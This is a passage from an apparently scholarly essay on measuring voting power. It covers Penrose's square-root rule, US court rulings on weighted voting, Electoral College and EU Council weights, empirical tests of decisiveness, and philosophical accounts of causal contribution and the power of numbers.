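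The method is also better suited to forming governments than to passing laws. In the German parliament elected in 2025, the far-right AfD has 152 of the 630 seats and a φ of 0.233. If no other party will form a coalition with it, its score on the new index is zero, which is a fair estimate of its chance of entering a government. But the AfD can still affect legislation, because its 152 votes would be enough to pass a bill that otherwise has only the 208 votes of the CDU/CSU.

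The results also depend on which groups are treated as single players. In the French National Assembly elected in 2024, Pitz and Ferraz first treat the left-wing alliance as one bloc. If nobody will work with either this bloc or the far right, the remaining 243 members fall short of the 289 needed for a majority, and the index gives every party zero. If only the radical part of the alliance is excluded along with the far right, the others have 367 seats and can form a majority. Nurmi warns in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices* that indices based on preferences can sometimes mislead as badly as the classic ones. Preference-based indices are useful when we have good evidence about preferences, but they depend more on the researcher's judgments than ψ does.

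### Theoretical power in court

American judges have had to decide whether a priori power should matter in law. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals considered Washington and Saratoga counties, where every town and city had one vote on the county board. Washington County's towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 inhabitants. Both boards proposed switching to weighted voting, and the court had to decide whether that would give people equal representation.

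The court allowed weighted voting, provided that each member's chance of casting a decisive vote was roughly proportional to the population the member represented. Someone who represented 5 percent of the people should have 5 percent of the voting power, like one member of a board of 20 equals. The standard is therefore relative, like the Banzhaf index. The court deliberately ignored the influence that members might gain through expertise, wealth or reputation. It said that experience with the new plans would be irrelevant, because only a member's theoretical power counted.

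The boards had not calculated these chances, so the New York Court of Appeals, divided four to three, rejected both plans and required a computer analysis of any future weighted plan. Banzhaf had submitted a brief in the case. Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that nobody had shown the plans to be unfair and that people who challenge a law normally have to prove their case. His objection was reasonable in 1967, when the calculations were expensive, but it has much less force now that an ordinary computer can do them for a county board in moments.

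The US Supreme Court was less receptive in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a case about Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis. The county's voters jointly elected eight state senators and 15 representatives, while voters in smaller districts elected far fewer. The plaintiffs used Banzhaf's method to argue that Marion County's voters had more than their share of power. The Court accepted the mathematics but said that the argument "remains a theoretical one", because it left out party affiliation, race, past voting and everything else that affects actual power. The Court also found too little evidence that the system shut Black residents of Indianapolis out of politics, and it overturned a lower court's decision against the county's single large district.

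In *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989), New York City used Banzhaf's method to defend the structure of its Board of Estimate. Three members elected by the whole city had two votes each, and the five borough presidents had one vote each, although Brooklyn had about 2.2 million people and Staten Island about 350,000. The city argued that the inequality between residents was much smaller when measured by Banzhaf's method than by comparing populations. The Court rejected the method as unrealistic, for the same reasons as in *Whitcomb*, and held that the board's structure was unconstitutional.

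The Court's complaint that the method is too theoretical applies equally to its own standard of equal population, a formal kind of equality that also ignores how people vote. A Republican in a solidly Democratic district has little hope of affecting who wins, but the Court treats that person's vote as equal to anyone else's if the district has the right number of inhabitants. The complaint is stronger against the particular calculation in *Whitcomb*, which was based on the assumption that voters in a large electorate behave like tossed coins. Researchers can test that assumption against election returns.

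The Court gave a better argument in *Morris*, which is that people are entitled to an equal share of representation whether or not it gives them an equal chance of affecting the outcome. A resident of Brooklyn who shares a borough president with 2.2 million people has a complaint against a system that gives Staten Island its own president, whatever their calculated chance of being decisive. The Court also thought that measuring each district's actual power over legislation would be a "difficult and ever-changing task".

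But comparing populations is not enough when representatives cast different numbers of votes. In the New York court's example, a legislator who represents 60 percent of the population has 60 percent of the votes, so votes match population perfectly, yet every other legislator is powerless. A court that looks only at population could not object to this, so the test in *Iannucci* is still valuable for weighted voting.

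New York's counties still use that test, although a federal judge struck down Nassau County's weighted voting in 1993. In its training slides, NYSAC, the state's association of counties, tells local officials to match voting power to population with the Banzhaf index. It describes voting power as how often a representative can be part of a winning coalition. That is not quite right, because even a dummy can be part of a winning coalition. The index counts only the winning coalitions that would lose without that representative.

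## Individual voters in large and small constituencies

The *Iannucci* test applies to the members of a county board, but most people affect a board's decisions only through the representative they help to choose. In a two-tier voting system, citizens vote within their constituency, and someone then casts that constituency's vote in a higher body. In the Electoral College, which elects the American president, almost every state gives all its votes to the candidate who comes first in that state. In the Council of the EU, a minister from each country's elected government casts that country's vote.

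A citizen in such a system is decisive only if changing her vote would change her constituency's result and changing her constituency's vote would change the final result. If constituencies vote independently, her chance of being decisive is the product of the chances of these two events. The first chance is smaller in a large constituency because it has more voters. The second is usually greater there because large constituencies have more weight. Whether she is more likely to be decisive in a large constituency or a small one depends on how quickly the first chance falls as the number of voters rises.

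### The square-root rule

Suppose that n citizens, an odd number, vote by tossing fair coins. One of them is decisive if the others split equally. The probability is 1/2 with three voters, 3/8 with five and 27 percent with nine. If there are 2m other voters, the probability of an equal split is

(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2²ᵐ).

Stirling's formula says that k! is close to √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ for large k. Putting this into the fraction cancels nearly everything and leaves 1/√(πm). Since m is about half of n, a citizen's chance of being decisive is approximately

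√(2/(πn)).

With a million voters, the chance of being decisive is about 1 in 1,250. With n voters, the chance is proportional to 1/√n because the number of yes votes typically differs from half by an amount that grows with √n. The likely totals therefore spread over a range of about that size, and only one of them is a tie.

Suppose that a federation has many states, including one with 1 million voters and another with 9 million, and that their weights in the higher body are 1 and 9. A voter in the larger state has about a 1 in 3,760 chance of swinging her state, a third of the chance that a voter in the smaller state has. But the larger state has about nine times the power of the smaller one, if power is proportional to weight as in Penrose's limit theorem. Its voters are therefore about three times as powerful as those in the smaller state. To give voters in both states equal power, the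 weights would have to be 1 and 3.

Penrose concluded in 1946 that a constituency's power in the higher body should be proportional to the square root of its population. A nation of 400 million people would then have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million, instead of a hundred times as many.

A second argument leads to the same rule. When n people vote by tossing coins, the winning side outnumbers the losing side by about √(2n/π) people on average, which is 800 in the smaller state and 2,400 in the larger one. Once opposing votes cancel out, the larger state's representative speaks for three times as many people as the smaller state's, although the population is nine times as large.

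### The Electoral College

Banzhaf applied this reasoning to presidential elections in 1968. New York had about 74 times as many people as Alaska, so a New Yorker had about one-ninth of an Alaskan's chance of swinging the state. But New York had 43 electoral votes to Alaska's 3, and Banzhaf calculated that, overall, the New Yorker was almost twice as powerful. The 3.312 in his title compares New York with the District of Columbia, an extreme case because the Constitution does not allow the District more electoral votes than the smallest state. New York's advantage over Maine, the state whose voters had the least power, was just under three to one.

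This result was surprising because every state receives two electoral votes regardless of its size, which most people thought favoured small states. Banzhaf wanted a direct national vote. He calculated that dividing each state's electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote would overcorrect, making an Alaskan more than five times as powerful as a New Yorker or a Californian.

In *Voting Power in the U.S. Electoral College*, Miller (2007) repeated the calculation with newer figures and found that a voter in California had 3.4 times the power of a voter in Montana. On the same assumptions, a direct national vote would give every voter more power than the present system gives anyone outside California.

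*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) explains how a voting system can reduce nearly everybody's power, using an example of nine voters who toss coins and decide by majority. The table gives each voter's chance of being decisive.

| Arrangement | Voters in a bloc | Voters outside |
|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – |

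If three of nine voters agree to cast all their votes for whichever side most of them prefer, they gain power. The other six lose power, so they have a reason to form blocs too. But when they do, everybody ends up with less power than at the start. Miller thinks something like this happened in the early nineteenth century. Legislators in large states saw that giving all their electoral votes to one candidate would increase their state's influence, and small states then had little choice but to do the same.

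### The EU Council

EU governments have argued about adopting the square-root rule. Machover (2007), in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, recounts two attempts. In one, before the Nice conference in 2000, Sweden proposed weights roughly proportional to the square root of population. Sweden wanted a simple formula that would keep giving small countries more weight per person, as earlier rules had done, and was not trying to implement Penrose's rule. Its proposed quota of about 72 percent was also too high for power to follow weight closely.

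In June 2007, Poland argued for the rule itself, in a version that Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski had devised and called the Jagiellonian Compromise. Each government's weight is proportional to the square root of its population, and the quota is set so that power matches weight as closely as possible. If the weights add up to 1, that quota is approximately

½ × (1 + √(sum of the squared weights)),

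which came to 61.57 percent for the 27 members of the time. Poland was almost alone. The governments instead chose the present double majority of states and population, which Machover considers much further from the square-root rule than the Nice rule was.

Machover, who supports the square-root rule, blames part of the failure on how the rule was presented. He says people can follow a calculation with square roots, but almost nobody outside the field can follow the argument for the quota. He recommends arguing for the weights alone, since any quota between about 55 and 69 percent would work nearly as well. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, also concludes that politicians, informed by theory, should decide the quota.

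### A coin that is slightly biased

The case for square-root weights is only as good as the coin-tossing model behind it, and small changes to that model have enormous effects. Suppose that each of a million voters independently votes yes with a known probability of 0.51 instead of 0.5. The chance of a tie is then the coin-toss figure multiplied by

(4 × 0.51 × 0.49)⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9996⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻²⁰⁰.

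The reduction is so large because a tie would require 10,000 fewer yes votes than the expected 510,000, a gap 20 times the typical deviation of about 500.

Nobody knows voters' inclinations that exactly, so a more natural model gives a state's voters a common but unknown probability of voting yes. One such model is Straffin's, in which every total number of yes votes is equally likely, so a voter's chance of being decisive is 1/n. More generally, if we have a forecast of the share of voters who will vote yes, the chance is about

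f(½) / n,

where f(½) is the forecast's probability density at one half. To find it, we take the probability that the share falls in a narrow band around 50 percent and divide it by the width of the band. For a bell-shaped forecast of 52 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, f(½) is about 10.6.

The table applies these models to the two states. The last column assumes that a state's power in the higher body remains proportional to its weight.

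| Chance that each voter votes yes | Decisive among 1 million | Decisive among 9 million | Weights that make voters equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 3,760 | 1 to 3 |
| Exactly 0.51 | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁵ | nothing sensible |
| Unknown, anything from 0 to 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 to 9 |
| Unknown, forecast of 52% ± 3 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 845,000 | 1 to 9 |

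The fair coin is an extreme assumption for estimating the chance of being decisive, although it looks like a neutral midpoint. If voters are independent and share a known probability, a tie is most likely when that probability is one half. The assumption also implies that large elections are very close. With a million voters, the result would fall between 49.9 and 50.1 percent about 95 times in 100.

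### What election returns show

If the square-root rule is right, larger constituencies must have closer elections, in percentage terms. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked whether they do. They collected the margin between the two leading parties, as a share of the vote, in six sets of elections:

- US presidential results by state, 1960–2000
- the lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984–90
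- US state senates, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- European national elections, 1950–98

In the last five sets they left out races in which the loser had less than 10 percent of the vote.

They then fitted a curve of the form c × nᵃ to the margins in each set. Coin tossing predicts an exponent a of −0.5, so a state with 100 times as many voters should have margins a tenth as wide. An exponent of 0 would mean size makes no difference. The best fit for presidential elections was −0.16, and in every other set the exponent was also closer to 0 than to −0.5. Gelman and colleagues summarise the pattern as an exponent of roughly −0.1. A voter's chance of being decisive is then proportional to n to the power −0.9, which is much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

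In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) estimate the chance of a tie from winning margins, because ties are too rare to count. They report that about 20,000 contested elections to the House of Representatives in a century produced no ties, and that about 500 ended within 1,000 votes. If those 500 results were spread evenly over the possible margins, about one election in 80,000 would be tied. By contrast, if 100,000 people voted by tossing coins, nearly every election would end within 1,000 votes.

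For the states with 1 million and 9 million voters, an exponent of −0.1 means that proportional weights make a voter in the larger state about 25 percent more powerful, not three times as powerful. Square-root weights would give her only 42 percent of the power of a voter in the smaller state. Gelman and colleagues therefore call proportional weights basically fair. They are fairer than square-root weights, but they still favor voters in large states, here by about 40 percent with the presidential exponent of −0.16. Weights proportional to population to the power 0.9, here 1 to 7.2, would fit the overall pattern better. Gelman and colleagues considered such weights but hesitated to recommend them, partly because a proportional rule is easier to explain.

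They also ran a simulation that shows why the square-root rule fails. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district and shifted all the districts in a given year by the same amount, so that the national result was a tie. Then they shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states the same sizes as the real ones. In these states the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin tossing predicts. The rule would work if California were a random collection of American districts. But Californians share a state economy and often respond to the same events, so their votes move together. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, and if it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its results would have varied only about a sixth as much as Vermont's.

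States do not vote independently of each other either, which causes a further problem at the higher tier. Utah is so Republican that if its vote were close, the Republican candidate would almost certainly have lost the country. A voter in Utah could then swing the state without affecting who became president. When Gelman, Gary King and John Boscardin estimated voters' chances of being decisive from forecasts for elections between 1952 and 1992, they found that the size of a state made little difference, and that how closely its politics matched the nation's mattered much more. Voters in the smallest states had a slightly better chance than average because of the two extra electoral votes.

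These results undermine Banzhaf's claim about the Electoral College, at least as a description of real elections. They are weaker evidence about the EU Council, because the European data come from national elections, which people decide on taxes, leaders and much else. Opinions on a Council proposal about fishing or chemicals might divide a country quite differently, though it would be surprising if they divided each country as if each person had tossed a coin.

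### How much do neighbours have to agree?

The square-root rule can hold even when neighbours agree to some extent. Gelman and colleagues show this with a simple model of a country that leans towards yes or no. The country divides into two regions, each of which copies the country's leaning but has a small chance of switching to the opposite. Each region divides into two districts that copy the region's leaning in the same way, and so on down to individual voters.

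If the chance of switching is more than about 15 percent at each step, the shared influence fades so quickly that margins still shrink as 1/√n. Below that level they shrink more slowly. The model matches the presidential results when the chance is only about 5 percent. It is not meant to describe voters realistically, but it shows that how quickly margins shrink depends on how far shared influences reach. The rule remains nearly accurate when families always vote together, but becomes much less accurate when opinion swings across a whole state.

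Later work on optimal weights reaches a similar conclusion. The mathematician Werner Kirsch looked for the weights that keep a council's decisions as close as possible to the popular vote. According to *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), he found in 2007 that these are square-root weights if voters are independent, but proportional weights if a strong enough "collective bias" pushes the voters in each constituency in the same direction. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) extends this work with models that physicists use for interacting magnetic particles. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reports the same pattern for weights that maximise the voters' total welfare, which are square-root weights if preferences are independent and proportional weights if everybody in a constituency wants the same thing.

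*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* also examines which weights give citizens an equal chance of being decisive. It finds that a proportional rule "quickly performs better" than a square-root rule as people within a constituency become more alike.

Grimmett distinguishes absolute influence, which is the chance of being decisive, from conditional influence, which is how much more likely a yes outcome is when a given voter votes yes than when she votes no. The two are equal when votes are independent but can differ when votes are correlated. In Straffin's model with a million voters, her absolute influence is one in a million, but her conditional influence is about one half, because her yes vote is good evidence that others are voting yes too. Grimmett uses conditional influence to connect Penrose's two arguments for square roots, but conditional influence is a poor measure of one person's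 power because most of it comes from votes she does not control.

### Should a constitution take account of how people vote?

Miller replies to Gelman and his colleagues with the veil-of-ignorance argument that people who write a constitution cannot know which states will be competitive in fifty years. Dennis Leech argues that every voter has a right to choose either way, so every combination of choices should count.

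Gelman and colleagues agree that weights should not depend on passing political patterns, and note that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes to make up for being one-sided. But they reply to Leech that counting all voters equally is different from counting all combinations of votes equally. A model can treat every voter the same way and still make neighbours likely to agree. They also think a general rule should fit reality on average, and that it is wrong to ignore a pattern that appears in every system they examined.

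Gelman and colleagues have the stronger argument. A designer behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know whether California will be Democratic or Republican, but knows that people who live in the same place tend to be affected by the same things. The square-root rule assumes that neighbours are no more likely to agree than strangers. If that is false, the rule gives people in large states a smaller chance of being decisive than people in small states, although it was meant to make those chances equal.

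There may still be good reasons to give small countries more weight per person. The EU is a union of states as well as of citizens, so its voting weights could be a compromise between equal weights for all states and weights proportional to population. Weighting states by the square root of population is one such compromise, but governments would have to defend it as a political bargain, since the mathematics of equal voting power does not support it for real electorates.

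### A voter's chance in a real election

Treating votes as coin tosses also greatly exaggerates the chance that one vote is decisive. In Miller's calculation, a Californian has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding a presidential election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates the average American's chance at 1 in 60 million, using state polls and forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to be decisive.

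Neyman (2024) made a similar estimate in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, using Nate Silver's forecasting model. In that model, one more percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania raised her chance of becoming president by about two points. A percentage point was about 68,000 votes, so each extra vote raised her chance by about 1 in 3.4 million. The figure was about 1 in 6 million for a typical swing state and 1 in 28 million for the country as a whole. Persuading a Trump voter to switch would have had twice the effect, because it changes the margin by two votes.

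These chances depend on what the forecaster knows. When Neyman repeated the calculation a week before the election, the race was still close and the figure for Pennsylvania had risen to about 1 in a million. Anyone who knew the final result in advance would have put the chance at zero.

In an election with a single tier, the chance of being decisive cannot be much below 1/n unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), proved this by assuming only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose that the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning and that the peak is on the favourite's side. The forecast's density then falls from the 50 percent mark through all the results in which the underdog wins. Those results cover half of the scale and have a total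 probability of 0.1, so their average density is 0.2. The density at the 50 percent mark must be at least as high, so the chance of being decisive is at least about 0.2/n. This limit does not apply to the million voters with a known probability of 0.51, because their result is a foregone conclusion.

Gelman and colleagues show that a voter's chance of changing the result of a large election is almost the same with recounts and court challenges as with a perfect count. Their finding answers the objection some people make that a single vote never settles a large election, because a result that close would be disputed, as Florida's was in 2000. Suppose that a candidate's chance of being declared the winner rises gradually from 0 to 1 as her true margin goes from 1,000 votes behind to 1,000 ahead. Each extra vote in that range raises her chance of winning only slightly, but a vote can have this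 effect in many more possible results than with a perfect count. These two differences almost cancel out.

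## Votes that help without being decisive

When a committee of three passes a proposal 3–0 under majority rule, no member is decisive, so this division adds nothing to any member's Penrose measure ψ. But those three votes were the only reason the proposal passed.

In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh compares such votes to the shots of two assassins who hit the same victim at the same moment. If either bullet alone would have killed the victim, neither assassin is decisive, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither helped. Philosophers call a result overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs. Abizadeh objects that the usual measures treat an overdetermined result as if no individual vote had helped to produce it.

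When an option wins by one vote, *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) describes the winning votes as jointly sufficient for the victory and individually necessary for it. When the margin is larger, as it is in most results in large bodies, the winning votes are still jointly sufficient, but no single vote is necessary.

One answer is that the group caused the result, even though none of its members did. Abizadeh and Vetta attribute this view to the philosopher David Lewis and to Brian Barry. They reply that a group can hardly cause anything if none of its members plays a causal part. This reply is convincing, because if neither assassin had any part in the killing, it is hard to see how the pair caused it.

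### Causing a result and constituting it

In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test of causal contribution that does not require decisiveness. A vote is a partial cause of a victory if it belongs to some set of votes that is just large enough to win and would fall short without it. Suppose a committee of five votes four to one in favor of a motion, and three yes votes are enough to pass it. Each of the four yes votes belongs to a set of three, so each helped to cause the result.

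Goldman took the test from J. L. Mackie's theory of causation, but dropped a condition that ruled out overdetermined results. Lawyers have a similar test, the NESS test, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees defined the size of a person's causal contribution by how often the person's act passes the NESS test.

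Berker (2025), in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, thinks that Goldman picked out nearly the right sets of votes for the wrong reason. Under Mackie's theory, one effect of a common cause can wrongly count as a cause of another. More fundamentally, Berker denies that votes cause results. If four of the five people in a room are right-handed, that makes it true that most people in the room are right-handed, but does not cause it. There is no delay between the two facts and no mechanism connecting them. Philosophers call this relation grounding, and Berker argues that yes votes ground a majority in the same way.

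Asking what would have happened otherwise is a poor test of grounding, because a fact can help make something true that would have been true without it. If two people are in a room, each makes it true that somebody is there, although it would still be true if one of them left. Similarly, each yes vote in a 4–1 result helps make it true that the proposal passed.

Berker is probably right that votes ground a majority rather than cause it. But people usually vote to affect later outcomes, such as whether a tax goes up, and votes do cause those. The distinction between grounding and causing also matters less for power than it first seems. If two people are in a room, each fully grounds the fact that somebody is there, but neither can empty the room just by leaving.

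Grounding also depends on how a rule is worded, which makes it a bad basis for measuring power. Suppose a proposal passes if the chair votes yes or if any two committee members do, and only the chair and member 2 vote yes. On Goldman's test, member 2 contributed nothing, because the chair's vote was enough. Berker thinks member 2 did contribute, because two members voted yes, which is enough under the rule. If the rule had said "the chair, or any two other members", member 2 would not have contributed, although the two versions give the same outcome however the committee votes. The rewording would not change what any member can do.

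Berker also refuses to divide responsibility for a result among the voters. If a committee of 1,000 passes a proposal by 560 to 440, any 501 of the yes votes are enough, and each yes voter belongs to about 89.5 percent of the possible sets of 501. In general, if a proposal needs m votes and gets w, each yes voter belongs to a fraction m/w of the possible sets of m yes voters. Berker does not regard this fraction as a share of the responsibility, just as a second person entering a room does not make the first only half responsible for somebody being there.

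The political theorist Richard Tuck avoids overdetermination by crediting only the first votes that make up a majority. If the committee of five counts its ballots one at a time, the first three yes votes decide the matter and the fourth does nothing. Berker objects that this cannot be right when four people raise their hands at once. If the ballots come out in random order, though, each yes voter has a 3/4 chance of being among the first three, which again equals m/w.

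### The recursive measure

Abizadeh also arrives at this fraction, but he does treat it as a degree of causal contribution. With the mathematician Adrian Vetta, he built it into a measure of voting power in 2022. Each voter gets a score in each division:

- A decisive voter scores 1.
- A voter on the losing side scores 0.
- For any other voter, take each division that differs from the actual one only because one person has left the winning side, and in which the outcome is still the same. The voter's score is the average of their scores in those divisions.

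The measure is called recursive because the last step may have to be repeated. If the voter is not decisive in one of the new divisions either, another person leaves the winning side, and so on. A voter's power is the average of these scores over all divisions, weighted by each division's probability.

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority and all vote yes. Any one of them could switch to no. If B or C switches, A is one of two yes voters and is decisive, so A scores 1. If A switches, A is on the losing side and scores 0. A's score in the 3–0 vote is the average over the three cases, (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and B and C each have the same score.

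The table shows A's scores in all eight divisions.

| How the votes fall | Divisions | Is A decisive? | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2 | no | 2/3 |
| A and one other against the third | 4 | yes | 1 |
| B and C against A | 2 | no | 0 |

If all divisions are equally likely, A's recursive power is (2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1)/8 = 2/3. A is decisive in four of the eight divisions, so ψ is 1/2. The difference comes from the two unanimous votes.

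In the company with the rule [51; 50, 49, 1], the recursive measure is 5/6 for A and 17/48, or about 0.35, for each of B and C, compared with 3/4 and 1/4 for ψ. B gains more than A because, when all three vote yes, B scores 0 under ψ but 1/2 under the recursive measure. When all three vote no, the recursive measure is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of B and C.

On the recursive measure, decisive voters always score 1, losing voters always score 0, and everyone else scores something in between. The measure is therefore at least ψ and at most the voter's chance of success, and it adds to ψ part of what Abizadeh and Vetta's opponents would call luck.

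The change is largest for veto holders. When ten voters must all agree, each has a ψ of 1/512. The recursive measure gives each of k no voters a score of 1/k, and a voter's average score over all divisions is about 0.101. This explains how the measure can satisfy the postulates about veto holders that ψ fails. Almost all of the 0.101 comes from divisions in which other people's no votes would have defeated the proposal anyway.

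### Credit and ability

Abizadeh and Vetta argue that anyone who equates power with the chance of being decisive must believe that a voter exercises power in a division only by being decisive. Defenders of ψ can reject this belief and agree that all three voters helped to pass the proposal. Power is an ability, and a measure of an ability does not have to assign credit for a particular result. They can say that ψ measures how often a voter can choose between two outcomes.

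Each of the two assassins has the power to kill, which he would show whenever the other missed. When both shoot straight, neither can save the victim by holding his fire. A measure that covers all possible circumstances already counts each assassin's ability to kill, because it includes the cases in which the other misses. It does not also need to count the case in which both hit. Similarly, ψ counts A's ability to pass a proposal in the divisions where B and C disagree.

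Abizadeh could reply that helping is an ability too. When B and C both vote yes, A can still choose whether to be one of the people who passed the proposal. A does have that choice, so the disagreement is partly about which ability the word "power" should refer to. Two tests suggest that ψ is closer to what people usually want to know.

One test is Morriss's price for a vote. An outsider who stands to win or lose £1 million on a proposal should pay up to ψ million pounds for A's vote, which is £500,000 under majority rule with three voters. The recursive measure would put the price at about £667,000. An outsider who paid that much would lose about £167,000 on average, because the extra money would buy only a part in results that would have happened anyway.

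The second test is what happens as the electorate grows. Suppose that an odd number N of voters decide by majority, so that (N + 1)/2 votes are enough. If w people are on the winning side, each of them scores (N + 1)/2 divided by w, so their scores always add up to (N + 1)/2. When all the voters are in the same position, each one's recursive power must therefore be

(N + 1) / (2N).

This is 2/3 for three voters, 3/5 for five, and just over 1/2 for a million and one. By this measure, a citizen in an electorate of a million has about three-quarters of the power of a member of a committee of three. It is hard to believe that the difference is so small. Measured by ψ, the committee member's power is 1/2 and the citizen's is about 1 in 1,250.

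The recursive measure looks much better as a measure of responsibility. Berker points out that when the US Supreme Court decides a case by 6–3, people praise or blame all six justices in the majority, although none of the six was decisive. A justice who helped make a terrible ruling could not excuse herself by saying that five colleagues agreed with her. If the question is whether a citizen took part in what the majority did, it is also not strange that her score hardly falls in a large electorate.

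Goldman thought this kind of responsibility gives people a reason to vote, since they can earn credit for a good result even in a landslide. Berker objects that wanting to earn credit is a self-regarding motive. His example is a professor who stays home to write because a colleague is sure to win a vote on tenure. The colleague would rightly be hurt, since the department is making an important decision together and the professor has left the others to make it. Neither argument depends on a voter having any power over the result.

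### Votes that move other votes

The usual definition of decisiveness also assumes that everyone else's vote stays the same when one voter switches. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, argue that this is wrong when voters influence each other. Suppose A, B and C decide by majority, B always copies A's vote, and all three vote no. On the usual definition A is not decisive, because B and C would still defeat the proposal if A switched. But if A had voted yes, B would have too, and the proposal would have passed. Beisbart and Bovens therefore give A a power of 1 on this occasion.

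They give B no power here. B follows A, but A does not follow B, so if B had voted yes, A and C would still have voted no. C has no power either, for the same reason.

Influence is usually weaker than this. Suppose that A and C are each equally likely to vote either way, independently of each other, and that B agrees with A nine times in ten. B might copy A on 90 percent of issues and deliberately do the opposite on the rest. When B copies A, A controls two votes and therefore the outcome. When B does the opposite, a switch by A makes B switch the other way, so the number of yes votes and the outcome stay the same. A therefore decides the outcome on 90 percent of issues and has a power of 0.9.

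The same agreement could also arise if B copied A on 80 percent of issues, always voted yes on 10 percent and always voted no on the remaining 10 percent. When B's vote is fixed, A can change the outcome only if C disagrees with B, which happens half the time. A's power is then 0.8 + 0.2 × ½, which is again 0.9. The table compares this calculation with the usual one, which holds the other votes fixed.

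| Voter | Chance of being decisive, other votes fixed | Power, allowing for influence |
|---|---|---|
| A, who leads | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B, who usually follows | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, who is independent | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This is an improvement for a posteriori power, because A can change the result by voting differently. It also gives a principled reason to treat a leader and an obedient follower as a bloc that the leader controls.

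Votes can be correlated without influencing each other, for example because A and other voters read the same newspaper. If A had voted differently, the newspaper would have been the same, and its other readers would have voted as they did. Beisbart and Bovens prove that if A's vote does not influence any other vote, their measure equals A's ordinary chance of being decisive, however strongly A's vote is correlated with other people's.

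### Numbers on one's side

Whether correlation can give a person power matters most for persistent minorities, groups that lose vote after vote because a larger group always votes the other way. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majority rule can violate political equality because it gives members of a persistent minority less power than other citizens, even when all votes have equal weight. In his view, people have more power when many others are disposed to act as they do, even if they don't control those others. He calls this the power of numbers. Elsewhere, he gives Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples of persistent minorities.

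ψ cannot detect any such inequality, since it ignores how people are inclined to vote. A realistic chance of being decisive may not detect it either. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a country of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters that regularly holds a plebiscite on white supremacy. Every white voter always votes yes and every black voter always votes no. Nobody of either race is ever decisive.

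Abizadeh and Vetta's formula does show a difference. In the only division that ever occurs, each white voter scores 1,500,001/2,000,001, or about 0.75, and each black voter scores 0. This is not yet evidence of unequal power, because the formula credits people only for the votes they actually cast. In the committee where two party colleagues always vote together, the third member scores 0 if she always disagrees with them and 2/3 if she always agrees. Her abilities are the same in both cases and only her opinions differ, so Barry would have called her higher score a matter of luck.

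Ingham and Kolodny therefore ask what each voter could achieve by voting either way. A white voter scores about 0.75 by voting yes and 0 by voting no. A black voter scores 0 by voting no, but by voting yes would join the winning side and score 1,500,001/2,000,002, also about 0.75. The two yes scores differ by less than one part in a million.

The obvious reply is that if one white voter had voted no, the others would have too. White voters agree because the same social forces shape their opinions, so for one of them to vote no, those forces must have been different. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking, because it supposes a different past to explain the different vote. With backtracking, a white voter wins whichever way he votes, while a black voter always loses.

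Ingham and Kolodny reject backtracking as a way of assessing what people can do. They imagine a man, Jones, who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers and rarely falls otherwise. One could argue that if he had prayed on a dry day, the forecast would have been for rain, and so it would probably have rained. But Jones obviously has no power over the weather. The right question is what would happen if he prayed and the forecast stayed the same.

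In another of their examples, a boss threatens to dismiss anyone who votes for a union, so no one does. If one worker had voted for the union, that might have been because the boss had never made the threat, and then everyone would have voted for it and it would have won. It would be wrong, and cruel, to tell the worker that she therefore has the power to help bring in a union.

These examples refute backtracking, and they agree with Beisbart and Bovens's result that correlation without influence adds nothing to a person's power. A general measure of power should not depend on a single day's vote, so one might average over many circumstances to defend the power of numbers. Ingham and Kolodny answer that averaging is harmless but does not help. If having many others on the same side gives a voter no extra power in any particular circumstance, it gives none on average.

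### A minority member with more power

Ingham and Kolodny also describe a case in which a voter who is usually in the minority is more likely to be decisive than one who is usually in the majority. Five voters decide by majority. Voters 4 and 5 always vote against voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 vote together, siding with voter 1 with probability p, which is less than one half, and otherwise with voters 4 and 5. Voter 1 is therefore usually in a minority of one, and voter 5 in a majority of four.

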